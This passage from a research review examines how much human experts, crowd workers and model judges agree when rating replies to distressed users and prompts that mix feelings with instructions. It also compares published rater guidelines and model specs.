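A limited literature search found no experiment that varies the number of intentions in a prompt and measures how much raters agree on the preferred reply. The claim that mixed prompts make preference labels less reliable therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on evidence from related tasks.

Hota and Jokinen's third experiment collected preferences by showing 29 people the same ten pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply came from a chatbot that had received a description of the user's intention and the other from a chatbot that had not. Participants chose the informed reply in 196 of 290 cases, or 67.6%. The researchers did not report how often participants agreed with each other, and the total is consistent with very different rates of agreement. If participants had split about two to one on every pair, any two of them would have agreed 55% of the time.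 If nearly all of them had favoured the informed reply on seven pairs and the other reply on three, agreement would have been as high as 96%. The researchers also chose the ten pairs from those with large differences in earlier ratings, so the results are a poor guide to closer comparisons.

Other preference data show that agreement also varies with the subject of the prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The experts agreed on 71.4% of judgements, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The paper attributes this to how easily experts can verify an answer. Questions about daily life may also carry more personal context and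 feeling, but nobody counted the intentions in them, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

A direct test would keep the replies fixed and vary the message. One group of raters would compare Replies A and B as answers to the bare request for a two-sentence email. A second group would see the request with the father's illness added, a third would also see the distress, and a fourth would also see the apology. Because longer messages take more work to read, some versions should instead add neutral facts of the same length. A benchmark that crosses distress with practical constraints comes closer to this design and is described later, with the scoring of separate parts.

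The test would also need pairs such as A and C, where one reply is at least as good as the other in every respect. If raters disagree because they weigh or interpret the intentions differently, adding intentions should lower agreement on A and B but leave it nearly unchanged on A and C. If agreement fell equally on both pairs, the more likely explanation would be that longer and more emotional messages make raters less careful. Having each rater judge some pairs twice would then show whether raters who disagree with each other are still consistent in their own judgements.

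## Which parts of a reply raters judge consistently, and which raters

The example of raters with different weights assumed that all raters give each reply the same scores for following the instruction and for warmth. Real raters agree closely on some qualities of a reply and very little on others, and their agreement also depends on who they are. Most of the evidence comes from studies of emotional support, in which people scored single replies or whole conversations instead of choosing between two replies. None of these studies was designed to examine messages that combine distress with a command. They are most informative about the parts of the hospital message that contain no request, namely the father's illness and the writer's state of mind.

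### Twenty-one questions about supportive replies

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and a person tries to help. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used the questions that came with each dataset, 21 in all:

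- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency, with a five-point scale.
- EPITOME covers posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit and has three questions with a three-point scale. They ask whether the reply expresses warmth ("emotional reactions"), asks about the writer's experience ("explorations") and communicates an understanding of it ("interpretations").
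- Perceived Empathy has nine questions with a seven-point scale. Six ask how far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The others cover emotional support, practical advice and the effort behind the reply.
- Lend an Ear has six questions with a five-point scale, about short chats with a simulated partner who has a problem at work. Three describe what a good listener does. The other three describe what a good listener avoids: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings.

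Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, answered every question independently after a brief overview. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts' scores with those of crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model. The table gives quadratically weighted kappa. The first column of figures is the median kappa across the three pairs of experts, and the other two give kappa for the crowd's score and the model's score against the median expert score.

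| Component | Framework | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Turning to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
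| Effort | Perceived Empathy | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Affirmed | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Emotional support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Accepted | Perceived Empathy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Cared for | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Seen | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
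| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
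| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the transcript, such as a question, a piece of advice or a story about the supporter's own life. They agreed less when they had to infer whether the supporter understood the problem, with a kappa of only 0.29 for interpretations and 0.43 for demonstrating understanding.

The median doesn't show which experts disagreed. On interpretations, two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The same expert differed from the other two on validating emotions, where those two agreed at 0.58. These low medians therefore result more from one person using a different standard than from general confusion about the question. In a panel of three, one such person can move a component from near the top of the table to near the bottom.

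The contrast between visible behaviour and inferred states also has exceptions. Whether someone would feel understood or validated has to be inferred as much as anything in the table, yet the experts agreed on these questions with kappas of 0.60 and 0.65. They may not have treated the questions as separate. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy components, the experts' scores on the other components predicted more than 90% of the variation. If so, experts who share a general impression that a reply is warm or cold will agree on all of these questions at once. However, the three Empathetic Dialogues questions overlapped just as much and had lower kappas, so overlap does not guarantee agreement.

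Fluency is entirely visible and came last. This is probably the kappa paradox again, since nearly all the replies were easy to read.

Raters can agree that a reply contains something and still disagree about whether it makes the reply better. Advice is the clearest example. The experts agreed well on how much practical advice and how much unsolicited advice a reply gave, but Perceived Empathy treats advice as a form of support and Lend an Ear treats it as a fault. Two raters who had learned different frameworks could agree perfectly on how much advice each of two replies gave and still prefer opposite ones.

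### Crowd workers, experts and the person who asked for help

Crowd workers agreed much less with the experts than the experts did with each other. The median kappa was 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, compared with 0.58 between experts, and the crowd workers' agreement with experts exceeded 0.58 only on emotional reactions. Crowd workers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

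Experts and crowd workers sometimes read the same words in opposite ways. In one chat, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowd worker agreed, but three others took it as validating the person's feelings, as encouraging the person to say more and as demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way.

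Crowd workers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with one another, even when the workers were trained or their ratings were averaged. The EPITOME workers had up to an hour of training with feedback, yet they agreed with the experts on explorations at only 0.51, compared with 0.76 between experts. Kumar and colleagues also found that the averaged ratings of several crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

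In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had asked for help agreed more with the crowd than with experts, which complicates the evidence that experts are the better judges. These seekers had rated the six components about feelings, from "understood" to "cared for", and their median kappa across the six was 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with experts. If a rating is supposed to show whether the person felt understood, the person's own answer is the natural standard for its validity. The experts' agreement with one another may instead reflect a shared theory of good listening.

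The comparison is weaker evidence against the experts than it looks, because kappa depends on both the order of the scores and their level. Suppose three seekers score their replies 5, 6 and 7. An expert who scores the same replies 3, 4 and 5 has put them in the same order, but the quadratically weighted kappa is only 0.25. A crowd worker who scores them 6, 5 and 7 gets 0.50 despite reversing the first two. The seekers mostly gave scores from 5 to 7 and the crowd workers also scored generously, which may explain part of the result, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

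A rater's generosity cancels out in preference labels because it raises both replies equally. It would be useful to know which group more often picks the reply the seeker would have picked, but we can't tell from these data because each seeker received only one reply.

A second dataset of users' own ratings, *SENSE-7*, suggests a limit to how well outsiders can match users' judgments. In it, 109 office workers rated how empathetic a chatbot had been in 695 of their own conversations. A language model given the conversations predicted the correct rating on a five-level scale 48.7% of the time, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' ratings. Participants' explanations often referred to expectations they had never stated to the chatbot, which even a well-trained outside rater cannot recover from the text. A single poor reply also substantially lowered a user's rating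 of the whole conversation, an effect that raters who see only one reply would miss.

The language model in the study by Kumar and colleagues came much closer to the experts than the crowd did, with a median kappa of 0.60. It also tended to agree with the experts on the components where they agreed with each other. The design favoured the model, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts, which is a steadier target than any single expert, and gave it a guide to empathic communication and three examples with expert scores.

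The model failed most clearly at judging whether replies dismissed emotions. The experts agreed with each other at 0.49 on this, but the model agreed with them at only 0.17, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. A developer who used these models to screen replies to distressed users could not have relied on them to catch replies that dismissed the distress.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

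Agreement was far lower when psychiatrists judged chatbots. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They collected 90 replies each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

Three psychiatrists first held a 90-minute calibration session to review the scales, score practice examples and discuss their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies alone on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot had written each reply. Every factor had a five-point scale with a written description of each level, and 5 was the best score. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC for one rater and for the average of all three, followed by each psychiatrist's mean score.

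| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
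| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even on active listening, differences between the replies accounted for less than a third of the variance in one psychiatrist's scores. The least reliable factor was boundaries, which concerned whether a reply made clear what a chatbot cannot do and when the user needs a professional. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

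Interviews after the scoring explained the gap. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised by how few replies did. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

The rubric allowed both readings. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where appropriate, a referral to professional care. Level 2 describes a reply that lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that refers the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither level. A clearer rubric might have removed some of this disagreement, but A or C would have had to score by a rule they did not agree with.

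Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. A constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha, so this value does not mean that C disliked the replies that A liked. Suppose one rater scores every reply 4 and another scores every reply 2. They differ by two points on every item, but two scores drawn at random from the pool are equal about half the time. The observed disagreement therefore exceeds the expected disagreement, and alpha is close to −1. If these two raters had compared pairs of replies on this factor, both would have recorded only ties.

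Strictness explains much less of the result for active listening, where the three averages were within 0.4 points of each other. The psychiatrists mostly disagreed on this measure about which replies were better, and that disagreement does carry over to preference labels.

The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist applied a coherent standard. A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might lead a person to close the chat and never try again. C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the average of the three scores reflects a standard that nobody holds, and that further calibration would make the psychiatrists conform without improving their judgement.

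The consistent gaps on boundaries support the first of these conclusions. The evidence for three complete philosophies is weaker, because the psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, and with one person per standard, a school of thought can't be separated from an individual's habits. C's high scores on the harm factors mean that C found the replies safer than the others did, since a 5 for severity on the published rubric means no foreseeable harm. The paper wrongly cites these scores as evidence that C saw more danger. C seems to have been strict about empathy and disclaimers and lenient about harm.

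Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores typically lay from their mean for each kind of problem. The distance was greatest for replies about hallucinations (0.602 points on a five-point scale), suicidal thoughts (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). Disagreement was therefore greater where a bad reply could do most harm, but suicidal thoughts and ADHD differed by only 0.137 points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256).

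Raters can disagree because each has to picture who will receive the reply. As B put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do". This applies equally to mixed prompts. One rater of the hospital message might picture a composed employee who wants to finish an errand, while another might picture someone in tears in a corridor.

The researchers wrote the messages at three levels of directness. In the least direct version of one message, a user hints that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate" and mentions bad mornings and looks from a spouse. In the most direct version, the user reports drinking far more than before. The paper breaks disagreement down by problem, severity and chatbot, but not by directness. The researchers have released the individual ratings, so others could calculate how disagreement varies with directness. More disagreement on the hints than on the plain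 statements would suggest that raters were interpreting the messages differently.

Industry figures look better at first. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Experts who rated the model's replies agreed between 71% and 77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

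This appears to be raw percentage agreement, so it is not comparable with a kappa or an ICC. If the experts had judged each reply simply acceptable or unacceptable and used the two labels equally often, the range would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they had accepted 80% of the replies, the same percentages would give a kappa of 0.09 to 0.28. The clinicians may therefore have agreed much more than the three psychiatrists did, or hardly more.

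### Why the two studies differ

The communication experts agreed with each other more than the psychiatrists did. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across the experts' 21 components and from −0.203 to 0.209 across the psychiatrists' eight factors, so the experts' lowest value was higher than the psychiatrists' highest. The choice of statistic cannot explain the gap, since both studies report alpha. Training cannot explain it either, since the psychiatrists had the longer preparation.

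The communication experts may have agreed more than the psychiatrists because they judged behaviours rather than norms. Many of their 21 questions were about how much of something a reply contains, whereas most of the psychiatrists' eight factors were about whether a reply is correct, safe or appropriate enough. This would explain why the psychiatrists agreed most on active listening and least on boundaries. But it doesn't explain the gap between the studies, because the psychiatrists' rubric also defined active listening largely through behaviours, namely paraphrasing and clarifying questions, and the ICC for it was only 0.295. The corresponding questions in Lend an Ear reached kappas of 0.43 and 0.69.

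The replies also differed. Kumar and colleagues used only replies written by people, some of whom were clumsy, brief or self-absorbed. The psychiatrists saw only replies from chatbots, which developers train to sound attentive and careful. On six of the eight factors, each of the three psychiatrists gave an average score of at least 3.5 out of 5. Neither study included both kinds of reply, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of authorship from the effects of the other differences between the studies.

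Who wrote the replies would affect the ICC mainly through how much the replies vary in quality, because the ICC falls when replies are alike, even if the raters are just as careful. The psychiatrists' ICC over all factors together was 0.269. If the true differences between replies had been twice as large and nothing else had changed, the variance due to replies would have quadrupled and the ICC would have been 0.60, close to the communication experts' median kappa of 0.58.

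A twofold difference in range is plausible but unproven. Selecting extreme examples does not explain it, because in three of the four datasets Kumar and colleagues took 10 conversations from the top quarter of crowd scores, 10 from the bottom quarter and 30 from the middle, which gives slightly fewer extremes than a random draw would.

Both panels had only three members, and the researchers chose them in opposite ways. One of the communication experts had trained with another and spent more than a year reviewing frameworks for empathic communication. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists to differ in specialty, theoretical orientation and patients. A panel with a shared background tends to agree more than one chosen for variety, whatever it is judging. With so few people, one strict disclaimer rule also had a large effect on the results for boundaries.

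The range of the replies and the choice of panel probably explain most of the gap, and the difference between behaviours and norms explains why agreement on boundaries was so low. Researchers could test this by giving both panels the same mixture of human and chatbot replies and both sets of questions. If the psychiatrists agreed well on the human replies, the range of replies would be the main cause, but if they still disagreed, the cause would be the panel.

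### What a larger panel buys

A third expert study, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), used far more raters. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 complete sessions in Japanese, in which one chatbot played the counsellor and another the client. The experts used scales adapted from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients voice their own reasons for change, and did not calibrate their scoring together.

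The ICC for one rater was between 0.20 and 0.26 for empathy, partnership, encouraging talk of change and overall quality. These values are close to the psychiatrists' figures and to the 0.241 for ordinary people who scored chatbot replies from the PRISM dataset. Single-rater reliability for chatbot text was therefore similarly low in three studies with very different raters. Only the communication experts, who read human replies, agreed more.

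However, a narrow range cannot be the whole reason. The chatbot counsellor had only a minimal instruction in some sessions and a structured procedure to follow in others. The experts' average scores for the two kinds of session differed by 0.8 to 1.1 points on the same four scales, yet individual experts still agreed poorly.

The study reports ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on these scales for the panel's average rating. Those values are for an average over all 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each session. For panels of that size, the formula for averages gives about 0.67 to 0.78, which is still a large improvement on a single rater.

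Adding raters stops being useful when reliability is as low as on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor softened the client's arguments against changing. Its single-rater ICC was 0.03. The simulated clients hardly ever resisted, so the experts had little softening to judge. By the formula, a panel needs about 10 raters to reach a reliability of 0.75 if the single-rater ICC is 0.23, 32 if it is 0.087, as for boundaries, and 97 if it is 0.03. A developer with such a scale would do better to find replies that differ on it, or to write a clearer question, than to hire 97 experts. For boundaries, 32 psychiatrists would give a stable average, but that average would depend on how many of them shared C's rule about disclaimers.

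### Cognitive and affective components

Researchers often sort the qualities of a supportive reply into cognitive ones, such as useful information, and affective ones, such as warmth. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested a version of the idea that raters agree more on the cognitive qualities. They used 1,000 counselling conversations, each with ten replies, one from the original dataset and nine from chatbots. Three people with psychiatric training and four language models scored the replies on seven attributes.

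The researchers averaged each chatbot's scores over all 1,000 conversations, then calculated how consistently each of the four model judges ranked the nine chatbots compared with the human experts. The table shows the range of this consistency ICC across the judges, next to the highest and lowest average scores the experts gave.

| Attribute | Type | Experts' averages for the nine chatbots | Consistency ICC |
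|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Affective | 3.20 to 4.72 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Guidance | Cognitive | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 3.32 to 4.76 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | Affective | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Understanding | Affective | 4.07 to 4.89 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Relevance | Cognitive | 4.08 to 4.89 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

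Consistency tracked the spread of the scores more closely than the type of attribute. Badawi and colleagues emphasise the strong results for guidance and informativeness and the greater uncertainty for empathy, but relevance and safety, which they also class as cognitive, had the lowest values. Consistency was high on the four attributes where the experts saw differences of about a point or more between chatbots, and lowest on safety, where the nine averages lay within half a point. Low consistency on safety may therefore mean only that all the chatbots seemed safe.

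These figures are weak evidence about single replies. Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes nearly all the noise in the label on one pair, so a judge can rank chatbots correctly and still often choose the wrong reply to a particular message. The figures also measure agreement between models and people, not among the people themselves.

In a follow-up, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored nine chatbot replies to each of 500 messages and could also name a favourite if they had one. They named one for only 260 messages. They may have left some blank out of haste, since the question was optional. Even so, a labelling task that forced a choice on every message would probably have collected many labels that reflected only weak preferences.

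### Choosing the raters

Crowd workers are suited to judging components that anyone can check in the text, such as whether a reply asks a question or keeps to two sentences. They are also closer than specialists to ordinary users, which matters if the aim is to learn how a reply will strike most people. They are poorly suited to distinctions that take training to notice. The sign of such a distinction is that experts agree with one another about a component, but the crowd's average does not move closer to the experts' as more workers are added. An earlier warning is that workers give the same sentence opposite labels, as with the dismissive remark.

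Experts can judge things the user may be unable to see, such as whether medical advice is correct or whether a comforting answer could delay treatment. They have no special authority on how much sympathy a particular person wanted along with an email. If experts agree with each other but match the prompt writers' choices no more often than chance, they are applying a professional standard to a question of personal need. This comparison should use choices between replies rather than scores, because experts score more strictly and would look worse than they are.

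The prompt's author knows best whether the reply met their need, but is a poor judge of errors that take expertise to spot and of effects that appear months later. If an author gives a high rating to a reply that fails a factual or clinical check, someone else should have judged that question. Authors are also hard to use at scale because each prompt has only one. For the same reason, inter-rater agreement can't be calculated for them, so their reliability has to be estimated from repeated judgements, which are covered later under the diagnosis of disagreement.

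Asking outsiders to imagine the author's feelings is a weaker substitute for asking the author. Crowd raters agreed with the seekers more than the experts did, but their agreement was still low (kappa 0.33), even though both groups had the full text of what the seeker had said.

Model judges are cheap to run and can apply a stated rule to a very large number of replies, but their scores can be consistent and still wrong. Kiuchi and colleagues had four models from mid-2026 score each counselling session three times. The ICC between runs of the same model was as high as 0.96 on some scales, yet all four models rated overall quality between 1.17 and 1.93 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. The models' explanations often cited a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick planning as strengths where the experts saw shallow reflection and premature advice.

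A uniform bonus like this would not change preference labels, but a reversed ranking would. The averages below show the overall quality of sessions by the same chatbot counsellor, GPT-4-turbo, when given a minimal instruction and when given the structured procedure.

| Rater | Minimal instruction | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |
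| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 favoured the sessions that the experts considered clearly worse, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two kinds almost equally. Yet all four models rated the structured sessions higher on empathy and partnership, as the experts did. Models can therefore recognise these parts of good counselling and still reach the wrong overall verdict. Developers can check for this failure by including pairs on which a qualified panel has a clear preference. A judge that reverses the panel's verdicts on those pairs should not label the rest, even if its own verdicts are consistent.

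## Instructions for raters and missing context

A developer has to tell its raters what "better" means. It does this in a labelling guide, the written instructions that every rater follows. Raters of the hospital message can disagree because they read it differently or because they weigh its parts differently. A guide can reduce both kinds of disagreement by supplying facts about the user that the message leaves out and by specifying which part of the message takes priority.

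### What a guide for mixed prompts has to settle

The guide's writers first have to decide which of the user's intentions count, such as whether a reply to the hospital message has to respond to the apology or mention the father. If the guide leaves this open, one rater will mark a reply down for not mentioning the father and another won't notice the omission.

Raters also need to know which consideration takes priority when two conflict. Hota and Jokinen's rule about what a reply should do first served this purpose in classifying prompts. The instruction "Consider both the task and the user's feelings" sets no priority, because it counts against both Reply A (the bare email) and Reply B (sympathy and an overlong email).

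A rule about acknowledging feelings needs more detail than it seems to. Raters must know whether any bad news triggers it or only a stated feeling, such as "I can't think straight", how much acknowledgement is enough, and whether a kind line counts toward a length limit. If it does, even Reply C, with its one kind line and two-sentence email, exceeds the limit.

Sympathy and advice can also be faults. A sentence about how worrying the situation must be is harmless above the email but a mistake inside it, because the user would be sending it to the manager. A suggestion to ask about family leave could be useful or presumptuous. The frameworks that Kumar and colleagues compared differ on whether advice counts as support, so raters without instructions on this point will probably disagree too.

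In the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its chatbots should behave, OpenAI (2024) gave a reason to settle such choices in advance. When a user asks for code without further instructions, a chatbot could return bare code or a chatty explanation. OpenAI argued that the best choice is hard to derive from a principle like "helpfulness" and that users benefit from a stable default. Raters whose only guidance is the word "helpful" face the same difficulty with every pair of responses.

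### Published instructions for raters

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, are an early example. Labellers judged whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. "Helpful" meant following the user's intention and helping with the task, which included answering the question the user meant to ask, not rambling, and not assuming context the user had not given. Kindness came under "harmless", as part of treating people with respect.

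While labelling the training data, labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. They were to favour the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as therapy or medical advice. A labeller who followed the instructions could therefore have given the same pair of outputs opposite labels in the two phases.

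Neither order settles which reply to the hospital message is better, since both are truthful and harmless. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked labellers which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This is a sensible question, but the answer depends on each rater's own taste.

OpenAI also selected its labellers partly for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on comparisons and on flagging sensitive content. Agreement among them is therefore partly a result of the selection. Difficult prompts were not rare. Labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts for training the reward model as ambiguous, and 26.3% as containing explicit constraints like "two sentences".

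Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a more recent and far more detailed guide in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero, or recorded that neither reply was valid. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part.

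Raters first considered overall helpfulness, which the guide defines as matching "the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" without unnecessary information. Correctness and completeness came next, with instruction-following ahead of factual accuracy, and then clarity. Length and complexity counted only when everything else was equal, and raters who thought two replies were tied had to slightly prefer the shorter one.

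The guide has no rule about acknowledging feelings, but its other rules favour Reply A. B breaks the length limit, and raters should call a reply "much better" when it follows all the instructions and the other does not. B's sympathy could also count as unnecessary information, and A would win a tie because it is shorter. A rater who wanted to choose B would have to argue from the spirit of the prompt. Together, these rules come close to an unwritten policy of putting the command first.

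Raters also skipped any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The guide's example is "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" The hospital message asks for no such advice, so raters would not have skipped it, but the dataset leaves out many of the messages in which distress matters most.

Each rater justified the choice in 10 to 50 words, giving reasons that the label does not record. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for common words linked to five qualities. They found that 49.4% mentioned correctness, 49.5% mentioned coherence, and 31.2% mentioned length or detail. None of the five qualities concerned warmth, so the search could not show how often raters thought about feelings.

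The justifications also suggest that instructions affect what raters pay attention to. Code raters had an extra instruction to check whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of their justifications mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction, though code differs from general prompts in other ways too.

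Guides for raters rank their criteria in different orders. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a company that supplies raters, puts helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness, and asks raters to explain any trade-off. In one of its two workflows, raters write the prompts themselves and then rank the replies, so they know what the prompt's author wanted. However, a prompt written for pay is unlikely to contain real distress.

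### How filtering raises the reported agreement

Wang and colleagues report a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.890, far above the other figures for chatbot replies in the earlier sections. They calculated it after cleaning the data. They removed any pair that at least one rater had marked as having no valid reply. For each remaining pair, they kept the three grades closest together, and if those still spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair as too subjective or carelessly judged. They attribute the high value to this cleaning and to strict recruitment and quality control.

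Cleaning of this kind can produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three raters each pick one of the six grades at random. Their grades lie within two points of each other in 60 of the 216 possible combinations, and if the developer keeps only those, the quadratically weighted kappa is 0.83. NVIDIA's raters were certainly not guessing, and a filter that removes few pairs raises kappa much less. But a kappa calculated after filtering means little unless readers also know what share of pairs the filter removed.

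On mixed prompts, the same procedure can remove disagreement between raters from the reward model's training data. Suppose five raters compare A with B and record −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2. The three closest grades all favour A, so the final label is "A is better" and doesn't reflect the two raters who chose B. If three raters had judged the pair and recorded −2, −2 and 2, the procedure would discard the pair. If they had recorded −1, −1 and 1, the average would round to zero, and Wang and colleagues left such ties out of reward-model training.

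### Descriptions of intended model behaviour

Published model specs resemble rater guides but serve another purpose. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, use the term "model spec" for a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. A developer may well base its rater guide on its model spec, but raters would still need instructions for choosing between two flawed replies.

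OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should look beyond specific instructions to people's intentions and values, while treating instructions as usually the clearest signal of what a person values. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, and care is one of the other four. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

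On this view, the command in the hospital message is strong evidence that the user wants a two-sentence email, and the distress is further evidence about what the user would value. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two relevant warnings from OpenAI. The first is that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user did not anticipate. The second is against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the user's judgement with its own. A rater could cite the first in favour of Reply B and the second in favour of Reply A.

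Mowshowitz also reports that when a request is ambiguous, the chatbot should cover all the possibilities if it can. This is good advice for writing a reply and leads naturally to Reply C, but it does not help a rater who has only A and B, each of which misses something.

The revision also removed guidance on kindness, which OpenAI had classed as style. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should have kept it. If a developer updated its rater guide to match such a change, raters would apply different criteria before and after the update. Anyone who pooled the two sets of labels could mistake the change of instructions for disagreement among raters.

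| Document | Purpose | What comes first | Where feelings come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT instructions, 2022 | Instructions for raters | Helpfulness in training data; truthfulness and harmlessness in final evaluations | Kindness, under harmlessness |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Instructions for raters | Overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness | No rule |
| Mercor, undated | Sample instructions for raters | Helpfulness, then accuracy | Mental harm, under harmlessness |
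| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2026 | Description of intended model behaviour | Faithfulness to human intent | A person's circumstances, under care |

### Giving raters the missing context

A priority rule cannot help raters who don't know what the user needed. An underspecified prompt leaves out information that determines which reply is better. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A cheerful answer about antioxidants would be wrong for a user with certain health conditions. The researchers tested whether raters agree more when given the missing facts.

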